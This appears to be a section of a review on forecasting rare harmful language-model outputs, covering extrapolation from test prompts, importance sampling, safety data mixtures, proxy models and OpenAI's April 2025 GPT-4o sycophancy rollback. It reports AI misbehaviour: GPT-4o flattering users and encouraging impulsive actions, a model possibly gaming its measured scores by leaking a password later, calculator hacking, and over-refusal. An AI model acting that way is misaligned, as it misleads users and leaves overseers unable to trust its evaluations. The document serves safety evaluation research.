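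A specific sentence poorly represents all the ways a model can give harmful help, so Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the key word. The average error in estimating the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This experiment is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it was smaller and covered only subjects on which the model did not fail easily.

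In all these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the deployment was at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. Forecasting for billions of requests requires extrapolating much further. Attackers also change their prompts in response to a model's refusals, which the experiments do not cover.

### Why a forecast can be far too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

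The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes it slightly too high. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most serious error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that users will send. If a new style of jailbreak makes up 0.1% of requests, 100 test prompts have about a 90% chance of including none, while 10,000 real requests will include about ten. The line is then fitted only to familiar prompts, so extending it gives no information about the new ones.

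This probably explains why the results were worse than those of Jones and colleagues, who generated all the prompts on a subject from one or two sets of instructions, whereas real users send more varied prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that estimates how often a behaviour occurs and identifies the kinds of prompt that cause it, which might help a developer find the missing ones.

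Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2. However, a model could learn to lower its measured scores without becoming safer, for example by giving the password later in its answer. The researchers found no such leaks when they checked thousands of longer answers.

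### Measuring small probabilities

Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to get similar accuracy to ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weighted each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful answer that is 100 times more likely under the unsafe version therefore counts as one-hundredth of a failure.

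In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling estimated the probability of a single specified output more accurately than extrapolation did on small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates for single prompts as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

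Angell and colleagues also showed how much harmful behaviour testing only one answer can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table compares one answer, made by always choosing the most probable token, with 10,000 sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.6% | 99.5% |
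| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 tied after one sample but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. Their ranking also changed as the number of samples grew, and the same could happen with models trained on two candidate mixtures. Small changes in wording mattered too. For one request, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

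### Comparing candidate mixtures

None of these studies used forecasts to choose a data mixture, but a developer could do so by training a model on each candidate mixture, measuring elicitation probabilities for the same prompts in each dangerous category, and comparing the forecasts at the expected number of requests. In the invented figures below, mixture C gives the line from the earlier example, and the line for mixture D rises by only 0.2 for each tenfold increase in prompts.

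| How rare the prompt is | Elicitation probability, mixture C | Elicitation probability, mixture D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0005% | 0.012% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 million (forecast) | 37% | 3.6% |

D looks worse than C on most of the high-risk test prompts and the same on the worst 1 in 1,000, but its forecast risk in a large deployment is ten times lower. A developer who compared averages would choose C.

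A tenfold difference is smaller than the typical forecast error for dangerous information, so one forecast per mixture would not be enough to choose between them. Using the same prompts for both mixtures should remove some of the shared noise. Averaging over many test sets also helps, and it halved the error in one experiment by Jones and colleagues. But if one mixture produces a curved tail and the other a straight one, the two forecasts will have different biases, which averaging does not remove.

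In the closest published test, Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models that write adversarial prompts would find the more effective prompt for a given amount of computation. Their forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Such forecasts are therefore better suited to rejecting a much more dangerous mixture than to ranking two similar ones.

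### Why a small proxy may be the wrong model to test

A proxy model may lack the capability that makes a behaviour dangerous. A model with 30 million parameters has not learned how to make a biological weapon, so its probability of giving correct instructions is close to zero whichever mixture it is trained on. In tests on that model, safety data would therefore appear to increase refusals of harmless requests without any benefit. Similarly, a proxy that cannot use a browser would never show calculator hacking, whatever its training data.

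A small proxy can also overstate the danger. On a single try, the 1-billion-parameter Llama in the table above gave harmful answers to about ten times as many requests as the 8-billion-parameter model. The judge rated whether an answer was harmful, not whether its instructions would work, so a small model can score as dangerous while offering little real help. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. No published experiment appears to track a rare dangerous behaviour from small proxies to a large target model while varying the mixture.

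Testing a harmless behaviour in place of a dangerous one could make proxy models more useful. The password game needs no dangerous knowledge, and Schwarzer and Niekum ran it on models with as few as 600 million parameters. A developer could use the game to see which mixtures make a model easier to talk out of following an instruction. It would not show what the target model could do once talked out of a refusal.

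### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to set a separate limit for each dangerous category, so that good results in one cannot offset failures in another. To show with 95% confidence that a category's failure rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Fifty categories would take 150,000 graded answers for every mixture. Requiring zero failures would also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% in every category has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests, and would almost certainly fail in at least one of the fifty categories. The developer therefore has to allow a few failures per category, and needs more tests to establish the same 0.1% bound.

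The target could also be the loss on the worst category instead of the average loss. The category with 0.03% of the weight then determines the whole target whenever it has the highest loss. Schwarzer and Niekum mention several training methods of this type, including Group DRO, and AutoMixAlign applies the same idea to tasks. However, with few examples per category, the worst one may be worst by chance, and a category that is hard for every model can dominate the choice of mixture. Over-refusal also has to be a category, or the search will favour mixtures that train models to refuse everything.

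The developer can also oversample rare cases in the test and correct for this afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a way to extend their replays to rare failures. If a category makes up 1 in 1,000 safety requests and the model passes 3,000 tests in that category, the upper bound on the category's contribution is about one failure per million safety requests. Reaching the same bound by drawing requests at their natural frequency would take about 3 million tests. The developer has to know how common the category is to make the correction, and the method does not cover failures outside the categories the developer thought of.

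Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, which is one reason they prefer extrapolation. The concern is greater for a model that can send messages or change files than for one that only writes text in an isolated test.

Regardless of any tests on proxies, the developer needs to test the target model after all its training. Only this test covers the model's full capabilities, but it comes late. If the model fails, the developer can still change the fine-tuning mixture and train again from the pretrained model, but changing the share of safety data in pretraining would mean repeating the most expensive stage.

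### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

All these remedies require the developer to measure the right behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the company did not. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within three days of starting the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

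The update changed the mix of reward signals in reinforcement learning, not the shares of text in a training corpus. One new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before the release specifically measured sycophancy. More tests of the existing kinds would not have helped, but the sycophancy was not rare, so a modest set of suitable prompts would probably have revealed it.

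OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. Its later replay method also includes an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour nobody listed in advance. Williams and colleagues found that this search would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, though they call this limited evidence because it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.
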